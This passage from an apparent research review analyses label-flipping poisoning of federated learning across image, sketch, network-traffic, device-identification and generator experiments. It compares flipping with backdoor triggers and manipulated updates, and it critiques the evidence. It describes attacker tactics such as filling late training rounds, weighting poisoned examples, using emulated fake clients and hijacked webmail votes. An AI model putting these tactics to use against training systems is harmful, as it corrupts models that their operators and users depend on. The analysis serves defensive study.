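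One attacker among the 50 clients had almost no effect. Five attackers lowered performance on the source class by 2 to 16 points, and 15 attackers lowered it by 20 to 50.

The most striking result is that the model no longer recognised any dogs when 40% of clients were malicious, although 60% of the dog pictures in the pooled data still had the right label. According to the threshold derived earlier, relabelling 40% of the dog pictures changes the prediction only for pictures that are at least a fifth as likely to show a cat as a dog. That can hardly be true of every dog in the test set. The random choice of clients doesn't explain the result either, since attackers had a majority in only about 31% of rounds.

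One possible reason is that a malicious client has no pictures labelled "dog", so its training lowers the dog score for every picture in its data. An honest client must raise the score for dogs without raising it for cats, which is harder. Pooled training would balance these effects after every batch, but here the server combined the clients' updates only after each client had made a full pass through its data.

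Overall accuracy in the same setting fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%. A loss of 69.2 points of recall in one of ten classes would by itself have lowered overall accuracy by 6.9 points, so recall in the other nine classes must have risen by a combined total of about 30 points. Most of that gain was presumably in the cat class, because a model that labels every ambiguous animal a cat will classify more of the real cats correctly.

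When 10% of clients were malicious, the side effects were much smaller. Recall for the target class rose by 0.3 to 3.0 points, depending on the pair, and recall for the other eight classes hardly changed for any pair, as in the earlier airplane example.

### Which classes are easiest to attack

The theory suggests that an attacker should choose two classes that the model already confuses, because more of their pictures are near ties. Tolpegin and colleagues expected this too but found no clear pattern. Airplanes had the largest fall of the three CIFAR-10 classes at four of the seven fractions of malicious clients, although the unattacked model hardly ever mistook them for birds. The researchers concluded that an attacker may have difficulty finding the most vulnerable pair.

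Part of this result comes from how they measured the loss. The unattacked model recognised only 69.2% of dogs, so that figure could not fall by more than 69.2 points, and it had reached zero by the 40% setting. The figure for airplanes started at roughly 82%, judging by runs that ended with a round of honest clients, so it could fall further. At the 20% and 30% settings, where no class had reached zero, the figure for dogs did fall the most.

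The clothing results are harder to reconcile with the theory. Of the three source classes, shirts were confused most often but never had the largest loss. Coats had the largest loss at five of the seven fractions of malicious clients. Trousers, which are easy to recognise, behaved more as the theory predicts. They lost 2.4 points when 20% of clients were malicious and 40.3 points when 30% were, which looks like a threshold, though well below one half.

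### Timing and the last round

Tolpegin and colleagues also limited the attack to part of the training. When attackers took part only before round 75, recall for the source class fell during those rounds but recovered quickly afterwards. The finished models were about as good as unattacked ones, though a few CIFAR-10 runs needed another 50 to 100 rounds to reach that level.

When the attack began at round 75, source-class recall swung widely from one round to the next. A round with three or four more attackers than the previous one could lower recall by 40 to 60 points, and a similar drop in attackers could raise it by as much. The finished model's quality therefore depended heavily on which clients the server happened to pick last. The table compares recall after a last round with at least one attacker and after a last round with none.

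| Source → target | At least one attacker | No attackers | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane → bird | 73.9% | 82.5% | 8.6 |
| Automobile → truck | 77.3% | 89.4% | 12.1 |
| Dog → cat | 57.5% | 73.1% | 15.6 |
| Trousers → dress | 84.3% | 96.3% | 11.9 |
| Coat → shirt | 51.5% | 89.6% | 38.1 |
| Shirt → T-shirt | 49.8% | 73.2% | 23.4 |

These differences account for much of the average damage at a malicious fraction of 10%. At least one of the five attackers takes part in the last round in about 42% of runs. If the model were unharmed in all the other runs, the average loss would be 42% of the value in the last column, or 16 points for coats, 7 for dogs and 5 for automobiles. The measured averages were 16.0, 7.9 and 6.0. The average loss of 16 points for coats is therefore a misleading forecast for a single run, which will probably end with a loss close to either zero or 40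 points.

The importance of the last round may also explain an inconsistency in the paper. For the same malicious fraction, the loss is 10.2 points for airplanes and 16.0 for coats in one set of results, but 6.3 and 10.0 in a second set. The two sets differ by less than 2 points for the other four pairs. If four of ten runs end with an attacker in the last round, the average loss for coats is about 15 points, but if only two do, it is about 8. However, Tolpegin and colleagues report a standard deviation of at most 1.45 points for the second set, which is far too small if single runs differ by almost 40. The loss at 10% is therefore uncertain by several points for some pairs.

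An attacker who knows that late rounds matter most can try to take part in more of them. Since phones usually train only while charging and on wi-fi, an attacker could keep its phones plugged in and connected while most honest users are carrying theirs around. To simulate this, Tolpegin and colleagues raised the attackers' chance of filling each place in a round to between 60% and 90%, starting at round 75. When at least 10% of clients were malicious, the source class could lose more than 20 points of recall, averaged over the remaining 125 rounds, and the loss grew with the attackers' availability. With fewer attackers, availability made little difference, because two attackers, for example, can fill at most two of the five places in a round.

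The quick recovery also helps defenders. An operator who could fill the last few rounds with trusted clients would probably undo most of the damage, even without identifying the attackers.

### Ten clients and a model that already works

Many developers now use federated learning only to adapt a pretrained model. Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026) tested label flipping in this setting in *Federated Art Chase*, for a summer school held in Paris in October 2026. The task was to recognise ten kinds of sketch from Quick, Draw!, a public collection of drawings from an online game.

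The experiments started with a small image network that had been trained on photographs and then centrally on 40,000 sketches, which brought its test accuracy to 97.5%. Ten clients, each with 1,015 to 1,890 sketches, then adapted the model over 50 rounds, and all ten took part in every round. The clients trained only its last layer, which has 12,810 parameters, or 1.3% of the network. Malicious clients relabelled all their circles as donuts.

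The data were non-IID, and some clients had many more circles than others. Perifanis and Pavlidis also drew a new set of malicious clients for each setting, so the five attackers in one run held far fewer circles than the three attackers in another.

| Malicious clients | Share of all training sketches | Relabelled share of circles | ASR | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0.6% | 97.6% |
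| 1 of 10 | 9.8% | 2.2% | 0.6% | 97.6% |
| 5 of 10 | 50.1% | 21.4% | 0.6% | 97.7% |
| 3 of 10 | 34.3% | 64.3% | 12.6% | 96.5% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 100% | 97.8% | 87.9% |

An ASR of 0.6% means that the model misclassified 3 of 500 test circles as donuts, the same number as without an attack. Attackers with half of the clients and half of the training data had no measurable effect because honest clients still held almost four fifths of the circles. Perifanis and Pavlidis conclude that the relabelled share, not the malicious fraction, determines the ASR. The results of their four attacks are consistent with that, but they ran each attack only once.

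The result for five attackers fits the threshold well. With 21.4% of circles relabelled, only drawings that are at least 57% as likely to be donuts as circles should change class. Few test circles can have been that ambiguous, since the unattacked model classified only three of them as donuts. In Tolpegin and colleagues' experiment, accuracy on dogs fell by 25.4 points at almost the same relabelled share, but their model already classified a fifth of all dogs as cats, and its last round might have included several attackers.

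### Why relabelling 64% of the circles did so little

With 64.3% of circles relabelled, the rule predicts that a fully trained model will classify even a perfect circle as a donut, but the model classified only one in eight test circles as a donut.

The ASR was still rising when training stopped, from 11.8% in round 40 to 12.6% in round 50, so more training might have raised it further. At that pace, however, it would have taken more than 450 further rounds to reach 50%. When all ten clients were malicious, the ASR passed 80% by round 7 from the same starting point. An accurate starting model can therefore slow the attack, but it does not prevent a rapid change when there are no honest clients to counteract it.

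The choice of sketches probably mattered more. Perifanis and Pavlidis gave the clients difficult drawings, those on which the starting model had the highest loss, but tested the result on ordinary ones. Of the 500 test circles, 403 had been part of the central training data. The threshold depends on the labels of examples that resemble the test picture, and few of the relabelled drawings were neat circles. A model can learn to classify lopsided circles as donuts and still classify neat ones correctly. Once no drawing is labelled "circle", however, no training example reinforces the correct answer for neat circles either.

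A third possible cause is the clients' optimiser, Adam, which adjusts the step for each parameter according to the recent size of its gradient. The threshold is based on the assumption that every example has the same influence, which is true when each client takes one plain gradient step. The three malicious clients held an average of 296 circles each and the seven honest ones an average of 70, so plain gradient steps would have given the attackers more influence over the circle score. Adam largely removes this advantage, because it lets a weak but consistent gradient move a parameter almost as far as a strong one. The server then weighted clients by their total number of sketches, which gave the honest clients 65.7% of the weight in the average. If every client's update changed the circle score by about the same amount, the honest clients would have almost twice as much influence as the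 attackers.

Repeating the run with plain gradient descent, and again with randomly chosen sketches, would show how much each factor contributed. Until then, the result is weak evidence that a model can generally still learn a class when most of its labels are wrong.

### Intrusion detection

An intrusion detector classifies network traffic as harmless or malicious. Each organisation sees only some of the attacks in circulation, so organisations have good reason to train a detector together, but they may not want to share their traffic records. With only two classes, flipping a label marks an attack as harmless or harmless traffic as an attack.

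In *Federated Learning Under Attack*, Nowroozi, Haider and colleagues (2024) used two clients and two public datasets of about a million traffic records each. They flipped between 1% and 25% of the labels at one client. On the first dataset, CIC, accuracy fell from 96.8% without an attack to 4.3% after 1% of the labels were flipped, with a reported ASR of 95.6%. They judged the attack a failure because a server would immediately notice such a large drop.

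Their ASR is the error rate. To calculate it, they flipped every label in the test set and measured the model's accuracy against the flipped labels. With two classes, each prediction that is wrong under the true labels is right under the flipped ones, so accuracy and ASR must add up to one. In all 20 of their label-flipping results, the sum lies between 0.997 and 1.004. The ASR therefore adds no information beyond the accuracy, and it cannot be compared with an ASR that counts how often the model assigns examples of a source class to a target class.

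This also affects the test of success, which requires both accuracy and ASR to be at least 40%. Since the two add up to 100%, an attack passes only if it leaves accuracy between 40% and 60%, close to the accuracy of guessing on balanced data. An attack that made the detector miss a quarter of all intrusions and did no other harm would count as a failure.

The results themselves are too erratic to be the effect of wrong labels. The table gives accuracy for some of the CIC runs.

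| Labels flipped at one of two clients | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 96.8% |
| 1% | 4.3% |
| 3% | 96.8% |
| 5% | 77.4% |
| 10% | 3.2% |
| 25% | 92.0% |

If the two clients hold equal amounts of data, flipping 1% of the labels at one of them makes about 0.5% of all labels wrong. That could not train a model to give the wrong answer 96% of the time.

The reported training losses suggest a different cause. A two-class model that gives both classes a probability of one half has a cross-entropy loss of 0.693. The clients' losses in these runs were between 0.64 and 0.75, and even the unattacked CIC model had a loss of 0.64. The models therefore seem barely trained, with most probabilities so close to one half that a slight shift could reverse thousands of predictions. In 19 of the 20 attacked runs, accuracy was above 67% when both clients' losses were below 0.693 and below 29% when both were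 above it. Nowroozi and colleagues also used a random learning rate, which may have contributed to the swings in accuracy. On the second collection, UNSW, four of the attacked models were more accurate than the unattacked one. These experiments therefore provide very little evidence for or against the effectiveness of label flipping.

The version of *Federated Learning Under Attack* accepted for publication (Nowroozi, 2025) reports that label flipping does not significantly affect the server's accuracy and that the server can easily detect it. The earlier version also called the attack easy to detect, but because accuracy collapsed.

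Other work on intrusion detection finds that label flipping does harm, though the amount varies. *Dependable federated learning for IoT intrusion detection* (2023) presents a defence that groups clients by similarity, and reports that it raised accuracy under label flipping from 84.3% to 97.1%. The attack must therefore have lowered the undefended model's accuracy by at least 12.8 points, a large loss for a measure that counts all traffic equally.

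Lavaur, Busnel and Autrel (2025) provide the broadest assessment in *Investigating the Impact of Label-flipping Attacks against Federated Learning*, which systematically varied the conditions. The attacks' effects ranged from severe to highly mitigated, depending on the dataset and on hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training. They also found that defending the model was difficult when clients' data differed. Results from a single dataset with one set of hyperparameters are therefore a poor guide to how another detector would perform.

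### Identifying devices

In *Robust Federated Learning for execution time-based device model identification under label-flipping attack*, Sánchez Sánchez, Huertas Celdrán and colleagues (2021) trained a model to recognise four versions of the Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, from how long each took to run the same code. Such a model could expose a counterfeit or a device posing as another. Five organisations held the data from 55 computers, and some had data from only one or two of the four versions. Without an attack, FedAvg produced a model that made 17 errors in about 550,000 tests.

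The researchers then made one, two or three organisations malicious and had each replace 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of its labels with random wrong ones. Accuracy stayed above 90% when the malicious organisations changed up to half of their labels, even when three of the five organisations were malicious. At 75% and above, accuracy fell to between 20% and 40% with just one malicious organisation, and to nearly zero in some cases.

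This sharp drop occurs where it does because there are four classes. If an organisation changes half of its labels, half of the examples in each class keep the correct label and about 17% get each of the three wrong ones. The correct label is still by far the most common, so even a model trained only on this organisation's data would mostly learn the right answer. If it changes 75%, all four labels are equally common, and above that the correct one is the rarest. A model trained on such data learns to predict wrong labels, so its accuracy can fall below the 25% expected from random guessing.

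If an attacker changes labels to the same wrong class every time, the wrong label becomes as common as the correct one in its data when 50% of labels are flipped, compared with 75% for random flips. Random flips waste much of the attacker's effort. They also make the attack look harmless in tests where malicious clients change only some of their labels.

The uneven division of the data probably explains why a single organisation can do such severe damage. One of the five organisations can hold most of the examples of a class, and its wrong labels then outnumber the correct ones in that class.

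Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues also tried other aggregation rules. With one malicious organisation, the median kept accuracy at about 90%. Krum scored 69% in every scenario because it always selected the model from the same honest organisation, and that model could recognise only two of the four versions. Krum blocked the attack here, but it also discarded the other honest organisations' models. Zeno, which ranks clients by how much their updates are expected to reduce the model's loss, reached 91% with one malicious organisation and stayed above 50% with two or three.

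### Image generators

Label flipping can also affect models that produce images. A conditional generator draws a picture to match a label, such as "2". In *Targeted Label-Flipping and Oversampling Attacks on Federated Conditional GANs*, Shah and Ghosh (2026) studied generators trained by 50 clients. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), the generator is trained against a second network, which is trained to distinguish generated pictures from real ones. In one experiment on FEMNIST, malicious clients relabelled every handwritten 3 as a 2, so that the generator would draw 3s when given the label "2".

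For a generator, the relevant quantity is the make-up of the pictures that carry the target label. Suppose both digits are equally common and a fraction $\alpha$ of clients relabels all its 3s. The pictures labelled "2" then include all the real 2s plus a fraction $\alpha$ of the 3s, so the share of 3s among them is

$$\beta = \frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}$$

With 10% of clients malicious, $\beta$ is 9%. It reaches only 50% even if every client is malicious, because the attackers don't relabel the real 2s. A generator that copies this mixture will produce a 3 at most half the time, whereas a classifier trained on the same data would label almost every 3 as a 2. Attackers can raise $\beta$ by giving the relabelled pictures more weight in their own training. If each counts five times, $\beta$ is 33% with 10% of clients malicious and 83% with all of them malicious.

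Shah and Ghosh measured success by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they become more different. They compared the 3s with the pictures that the generator produced for the label "2", so a lower divergence means a more successful attack. It was 221 without an attack.

| Malicious clients out of 50 | Plain flip | Relabelled pictures count five times |
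|---|---|---|
| 5 | 223 | 201 |
| 10 | 223 | 190 |
| 15 | 193 | 175 |
| 25 | 156 | 162 |
| 50 | 142 | 109 |

The plain flip had no visible effect with up to 10 malicious clients. Results were similar for handwritten digits from another collection and for cats relabelled as dogs, with little or no change at 5 and 10 malicious clients and a clear change at 15.

Shah and Ghosh also argue that the attack is hard to notice, because in their theory the damage grows in proportion to $\beta$ while the change in the pictures for the target label grows only with $\beta^2$. Their measurements don't fit this theory well. Five malicious clients using the plain flip should have caused about 3% of the change that 50 caused, but the divergence from the original 2s rose from 0.4 to 40, almost half of its eventual value of 82. The 0.4 may come from comparing the unattacked generator with itself, in which case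 ordinary differences between two training runs would account for part of the rise.

Their evidence more strongly supports the simpler point that averages over all classes hide the attack. They used the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how far generated pictures are from real ones. In the strongest FEMNIST attack, the distance rose only from 28.4 to 30.1 over all classes, but from 31.7 to 89.4 for the target class.

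### The results side by side

The table lists the main results with plain averaging or FedAvg. A dash means that the relabelled share of the class is not known.

| Study and task | Malicious fraction | Relabelled share | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tolpegin and colleagues, dog → cat | 10% | About 10% | Fall in recall | 7.9 points |
| Same | 20% | About 20% | Fall in recall | 25.4 points |
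| Same | 40% | About 40% | Fall in recall | 69.2 points, to zero |
| Same study, trousers → dress | 20% | About 20% | Fall in recall | 2.4 points |
| Same | 30% | About 30% | Fall in recall | 40.3 points |
| Perifanis and Pavlidis, circle → donut | 50% | 21.4% | ASR | 0.6%, as without attack |
| Same | 30% | 64.3% | ASR | 12.6% |
| Same | 100% | 100% | ASR | 97.8% |
| Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues, devices, half of labels flipped | 20% to 60% | – | Accuracy | Above 90% |
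| Same, at least three quarters flipped | 20% | – | Accuracy | 20% to 40% |
| Nowroozi and colleagues, network traffic, 1% of labels flipped | 50% | – | Accuracy | 4.3%, probably a training failure |
| Shah and Ghosh, generated digits, plain flip | 20% | About 20% | Divergence of 3s from drawn "2"s | 223, against 221 without attack |

These experiments do not give a typical success rate, even for attacks of the same size. With about a fifth of the source class relabelled, the seven classifier results range from no effect for circles to a loss of 29.2 points for coats. Converting the results to one measure would not remove this spread, because six of the seven come from the same study and already share a measure. The spread reflects how clearly the classes differ, how the clients train and, where the server picks only a few clients per round, which clients take part at the end. An average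 over all these experiments would mostly reflect the researchers' choice of classes and settings.

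## Simulations of large deployments and reports from working systems

In experiments with small groups, label flipping usually had little effect until attackers controlled about a tenth of the clients. In an app with hundreds of millions of users, a tenth would be tens of millions of phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that no realistic attacker could control so many, and that results from small groups are therefore weak evidence about large systems.

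### The price of a malicious fraction

Shejwalkar and colleagues' main example is Gboard, which has about a billion installations. Many published attacks assume that the attacker controls up to 25% of clients, which for Gboard would mean 250 million Android devices. Buying that many phones at about $25 each would cost more than $6 billion. An attacker could instead rent a botnet (a network of hijacked devices) or build one by planting malicious code in a popular app. The attacker would also have to evade Android's malware scanners and abuse checks. Shejwalkar and colleagues add that anyone with such a botnet could make money more directly through stolen passwords, advertising fraud or ransomware.

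Four researchers, two of whom worked at Google, estimate that attackers could in practice control at most 0.1% of clients if they change only the training data, and at most 0.01% if they break into the software and rewrite updates. These limits are expert judgements based on surveys of the field and discussions among specialists, not measurements.

The argument also depends on the size of the system. In Gboard, 0.1% of clients is a million phones. In an app with 10,000 users, an attacker could reach 10% with 1,000 phones, for about $25,000.

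### Simulations with thousands of clients

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested their argument on three datasets. They divided FEMNIST, which has 62 classes of handwritten characters, among 34,000 clients, CIFAR-10 among 1,000, and Purchase, which has 100 classes of shopping records, among 5,000. The malicious clients used the static or dynamic flip, which mislabels every class, and padded their data with noisy copies. The table shows the runs that used plain averaging with 0.1% of clients malicious.

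| | FEMNIST | CIFAR-10 | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious clients | 34 | 1 | 5 |
| Clients selected per round | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Rounds | 500 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Expected rounds with an attacker | 24 | 25 | 12 |
| Examples per honest client (average) | 20 | 50 | 37 |
| Examples per malicious client | 20,000 | 50,000 | 20,000 |
| Accuracy without attack | 83.4% | 86.6% | 85.4% |
| Accuracy with attack | 81.4% | 85.1% | 85.3% |

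On CIFAR-10, a single malicious client lowered accuracy by 1.5 points even though it took part in only about one round in 40. However, it trained on about as many images as all the honest clients combined.

The FEMNIST result is uncertain. The figures in the table come from the paper's introduction and imply a loss of 2 points, but in the results section Shejwalkar and colleagues report a loss of about 5 points from a starting accuracy of 82.3%. Both figures appear in the version accepted for the 2022 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. The losses they report for model poisoning also differ, from 10 points in the introduction to about 2 points in the results section. Elsewhere they call the effect of flipped labels on FEMNIST negligible even when 1% of clients are malicious and each has a thousand times the usual amount of data. The run with the 5-point loss had the same amount of data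 per attacker but only a tenth as many attackers.

The difference matters because the same researchers call a fall from 85% to between 78% and 82%, a loss of 3 to 7 points, significant for a commercial service. A 5-point loss is within that range, while a 2-point loss is just below it. The starting accuracy for Purchase is also inconsistent. It is 85.4% in the introduction and 81.2% in the appendix, a gap about 40 times the reported effect of the attack.

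### Why the losses were small

Shejwalkar and colleagues attribute the small losses to random client selection, since most rounds contain no attacker and honest clients can repair the model between attacks. This can't be the whole explanation, because larger rounds are more likely to include an attacker. When they varied the number of clients per round, with 1% of clients malicious, the effect of data poisoning didn't noticeably change. The protection probably comes from the attackers' small average share of the updates, which doesn't depend on the size of the round.

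The measure of attack impact also makes the model look more robust, because it counts only the best round. When 39 rounds out of 40 contain no attacker, the best round is very likely to be one in which the model has recovered. This measure suits an operator who tests every version and keeps the best one, but it could miss serious damage if the operator releases the last version.

Cao and Gong (2022) similarly object in *MPAF* that security depends on the worst case, and that one malicious client selected near the end of training can do substantial harm. Their attack manipulates updates rather than labels, but Tolpegin and colleagues also saw large losses from flipped labels in the last round. In those experiments, however, one attacker made up a fifth of the clients in a round. An attacker among 50 clients with similar amounts of data would have only 2% of the weight, and if 0.1% of all clients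 were malicious, only about one run in 20 would end with an attacker in the last round.

### Limits on each client's influence

The attackers in these simulations were strong mainly because they had so much data. In the FEMNIST runs, each client trained for five passes over its data in batches of ten. An honest client with 20 examples therefore took 10 training steps per round, while a malicious one with 20,000 took 10,000 and could move its model much further from the shared one. If the server also weighted clients by their number of examples, one such attacker among 50 clients would have about 95% of the weight.

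A limit on the size of each client's dataset removes most of this advantage. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider 100 times the average a realistic maximum, partly because a phone can't process much more in the time available for a round. They report negligible losses with realistic amounts of poisoned data, even when 10% of clients are malicious. Elsewhere, though, they say the losses under plain averaging are "non-trivial" and depend on the dataset.

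The server doesn't need to see the data to apply such a limit, because the training program on the phone can stop after a fixed number of examples. An attacker can get around this by modifying the program, but not just by changing labels. The limit also does nothing against clients that mislabel ordinary amounts of data, such as the attackers in Tolpegin and colleagues' study, who held no more pictures than anyone else.

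In norm bounding, the server sets a maximum length for client updates and shrinks any that exceed it. If the maximum is 2 and a client sends an update of length 10, the server multiplies every number in it by 0.2, then averages as usual. The shortened update still points in the same direction, so flipped labels keep some of their effect.

With up to 1% of clients malicious, norm bounding, trimmed mean and Multi-Krum each kept the accuracy loss below 1 point in most settings. Multi-Krum is a version of Krum that averages several selected updates instead of keeping one. Norm bounding needs much less computation than Multi-Krum, which compares every pair of updates, or about 12.5 million pairs for 5,000 clients. On CIFAR-10 without an attack, norm bounding scored 86.6%, the same as plain averaging, while the original Krum scored 46.9%. Label flipping succeeded against norm bounding when 10%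 of clients were malicious and had very large datasets.

### Harm to a single class

These results all concern overall accuracy under attacks on every class, so they don't show how much an attacker could harm a single class. On Purchase, which has 100 classes, if recall in a typical class dropped to zero, overall accuracy would fall by only about 1 point, which Shejwalkar and colleagues treat as negligible.

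If the attacked class is spread evenly across clients, a malicious fraction of 0.1% should do very little. Tolpegin and colleagues found almost no loss of source-class recall with 2% of clients malicious, 20 times that fraction. The risk is greater when few clients hold the class. Suppose a keyboard app has a billion users, of whom 2 million write in a certain language. An attacker who adds a million phones, all set to that language, would supply about a third of the training data for that language, although the malicious fraction is only 0.1%. This could severely damage predictions in that language without visibly changing the average over all users.

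### Attackers among the customers of banks and hospitals

Shejwalkar and colleagues report that data poisoning had no meaningful effect on cross-silo systems, even with plain averaging. They simulated 50 institutions, such as banks, with equal numbers of customers. The attackers were customers who gave their bank mislabelled data, each supplying 100 times the usual amount. The researchers either spread these customers across all the banks or concentrated them in a few.

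Each bank had 2% of all customers, so attackers who made up 1% of customers could all use the same bank. Their data would overwhelm that bank's honest records, but the other 49 banks would outweigh it in the average.

The simulation doesn't cover a small consortium in which a member itself flips labels. In the experiment by Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues, one malicious organisation out of five could do severe damage. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that contracts and professionally maintained software make it unlikely that anyone could take over an institution's systems and manipulate its updates. A dishonest member would not have to break into anything, although a contract may also deter it from flipping labels.

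### Fake clients

The 0.1% ceiling is based on the assumption that the operator can keep fake clients out. Cao and Gong dispute this assumption, pointing out that an attacker can use free software to run many emulated Android phones on one computer, which costs far less than hijacking real phones. Their fake clients have no genuine data and send manipulated updates. A label flipper, by contrast, would need examples to mislabel, but public pictures or text would probably be enough for many tasks.

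Shejwalkar and colleagues had already argued that a company whose system admits millions of fake accounts should improve its identity checks before it uses federated learning. That is sensible advice, but some operators may not have followed it.

*Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024) largely reconciles the two positions. Houmansadr also co-wrote the study with the 0.1% ceiling. The paper distinguishes attackers who hijack real clients, and usually control less than 1% of the total, from those who create fake clients and may control more than 10%. It describes Gboard and Siri as well protected against fake clients, but says that apps built on third-party software may not be. Internet-connected cameras and routers are an intermediate case, because criminals already sell access to hijacked ones.

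Mozaffari and colleagues also show how fake clients could obtain realistic data. Their attacker hijacks a few real clients, trains an image generator on those clients' pictures, and uses the generated pictures to craft harmful updates. The attacker could presumably also flip the labels on the generated pictures. Therefore, only an operator that can verify its clients can reasonably assume that a low fraction of them are malicious.

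### Later studies of realistic conditions

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, ran similar tests with image, text and tabular data. They simulated slow devices and lost connections, and selected clients at random. Backdoor attacks were less reliable than under idealised conditions, but several still worked well on images and text. The researchers also implemented label flipping but left the results out of the published version.

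Chen and colleagues regard 1% to 10% of clients as a realistic share of attackers, which differs from Shejwalkar and colleagues' figure by a factor of 10 to 100. With only 100 simulated clients, a single attacker already makes up 1%. They also compared 14 federated learning platforms and found that only three offered a robust aggregation rule. Operators of the others would have to add their own protection.

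Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025) reviewed 50 papers on defences in *Decoding FL Defenses* and found that about 40% relied on simple attacks, among which they count label flipping. They warn that such tests can make a defence look stronger than it is. In their own experiments they usually made 20% of clients malicious, to match earlier work, even though two of them had helped set the 0.1% ceiling.

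No independent team seems to have repeated the label-flipping runs at 0.1%. The figures for FEMNIST conflict, so a replication would be useful. It should report recall for each class as well as overall accuracy.

### False reports in working systems

The best evidence of real attackers who manipulate labels comes from email. *Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011) studied four months of votes by users of a large webmail provider. Spammers had hijacked accounts and used them to vote "not spam" on their own messages. The filter treated the messages as legitimate, so the spammers could keep sending from the same internet addresses for longer. The paper's detection method found 1.1 million accounts that were probably involved, and wrongly flagged 0.17% of honest ones.

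That is about as many accounts as the million phones that would make up 0.1% of Gboard's users. The comparison weakens the argument that botnet owners have better uses for their bots, because these spammers already used hijacked accounts to send spam, and the false votes helped that spam get through. It doesn't refute the ceiling, because a webmail account is much easier to hijack than a phone.

Attackers were still using the tactic years later, when they tried to skew Gmail's filter in late 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein describes the attempts but doesn't say how many accounts took part or whether the filter became less accurate. Gmail also combined several classifiers with a system that tracks senders' reputations, so misleading one classifier would not necessarily have let the spam through. Bursztein recommends limiting how many examples each user can contribute, or giving less weight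 to users who report a lot. Both measures follow the same principle as a limit on the size of a client's dataset, but are easier to enforce when the company can see the reports.

False reports can also target legitimate content. Bursztein reports that in 2017, users of the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app to lower its app store ranking. Bursztein advises companies to expect abuse of any feedback mechanism.

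None of these accounts describes a federated system. There seems to be no public report of label flipping in a deployed one, including in news coverage, though incident databases or company records might contain a case.

The lack of reports is weak evidence that nobody has tried. An operator can't see the labels on users' phones, and a small drop in accuracy is hard to notice without a reliable estimate of how accurate the model should be. As Shejwalkar and colleagues point out, a company whose model reaches 80% accuracy may never learn that 85% was possible. Companies that discover an attack have little reason to publicise it. A collapse that millions of users noticed would be much harder to hide, so the lack of reports is stronger evidence against large, visible failures than against small or narrowly targeted attacks.

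## Comparisons with backdoors, manipulated updates and selected label changes

The evidence so far compares label flipping with no attack, but whether its success is low also depends on what the same attacker could achieve by other means. The few studies that test several attacks in one setup have flaws, but they help explain why plain flips usually achieve little. Other work shows that attackers can do much more with wrong labels if they choose carefully which labels to change, or if they add enough fake clients.

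### Backdoors

To plant a backdoor, an attacker adds a trigger, such as a small white pattern in one corner, to some of its training pictures and gives them the target label. The trained model should then classify ordinary pictures correctly and assign the target label only to pictures with the trigger. The attacker usually also has to add the trigger to the pictures it wants misclassified later, which a label flipper doesn't need to do.

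In their sketch study, Perifanis and Pavlidis ran a backdoor and a label flip on the same ten clients. For the backdoor, each malicious client added a fixed 32-pixel pattern to 20% of its sketches, none of them donuts, and labelled them as donuts. The backdoor's ASR is the share of 4,500 test sketches from the other nine classes that the model classified as donuts when the pattern was added.

| Malicious clients | Relabelled circles | ASR of the flip | Sketches with trigger | ASR of the backdoor |
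|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.6% | 0 | 0.4% |
| 1 of 10 | 31 | 0.6% | 242 | 0.7% |
| 3 of 10 | 888 | 12.6% | 843 | 21.9% |
| 5 of 10 | 296 | 0.6% | 1,234 | 31.3% |
| 10 of 10 | 1,381 | 97.8% | 2,462 | 54.7% |

The backdoor lowered the finished model's overall accuracy by at most 0.8 points, so an operator who checked only that figure would probably miss it.

The runs with three malicious clients are the fairest comparison, because the label flip and the backdoor altered similar numbers of sketches. With five malicious clients, the flip failed because those clients held few circles. The backdoor avoided this problem because it can use pictures from almost any class.

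The threshold derived earlier helps explain the difference, because it depends on how all the examples that look alike are labelled. In the run with three malicious clients, honest clients still held 493 correctly labelled circles, which counteracted the wrong labels. No honest client had a sketch with the white pattern, so every such sketch in the pooled data was labelled "donut".

Training on honest data still weakens the backdoor indirectly. A circle with a white pattern in the corner looks mostly like a circle, and honest clients train the model to classify circles correctly. The model can fit both sets of labels only by learning to respond to the pattern. That was difficult here because the clients trained only the last layer, which could use only the traces of the pattern that the fixed layers picked up. With five malicious clients, the backdoor's ASR was still rising when training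 stopped, from 27.3% to 31.3% over the last ten rounds.

Label flipping was a stronger attack than the backdoor when every client was malicious. No correctly labelled circles remained, and the last layer only had to map a shape the network already recognised to a new label. For the backdoor, the model still had to learn a new pattern, and 80% of each client's sketches were unaltered. An attacker who controls every client has no need to attack the system, but the result suggests that plain flips are weak mainly because correct labels from honest clients counteract them.

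Each setting was run only once, and the two success rates were measured on different test images, so the exact gaps may not carry over to other systems.

Some backdoors use a natural but unusual property as the trigger, such as stripes behind a car, so the attacker only has to change labels. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that simple label flipping can insert a backdoor despite advanced defences, although it hardly affects a model's overall accuracy. *A Survey on Vulnerability of Federated Learning* (Xie, Hu and colleagues, 2023) describes a related attack on rare examples. It worked best when the attackers held most of those examples, and honest updates erased it as honest clients held more of them. A label flip on a rare kind of input can therefore work much like a backdoor, because in both cases honest clients have few examples to counteract it.

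### Manipulated updates

Model poisoning changes the update that a client sends. Xie and colleagues classify label flipping as an attack on data alone and backdoors as attacks on both data and updates, but the backdoor in the sketch study changed only data. One attack can be both a backdoor and model poisoning, because "backdoor" describes the attacker's goal and "model poisoning" describes the method.

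An attacker who controls the update can do everything a label flipper can, by training on flipped labels and sending the result, and can also send updates that no training data would produce. Shejwalkar and colleagues illustrate this with the function max(*x*, *y*), whose derivative with respect to *x* is always 0 or 1. Changing the data can only switch the derivative between those values, but an attacker who controls the update can report 1,000. In the researchers' own attack, malicious clients train the model to make more errors, then multiply the resulting update by a very large number.

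The table shows how much each attack reduced accuracy under plain averaging, according to the paper's introduction. The percentages of clients are the researchers' limits for each type of attacker.

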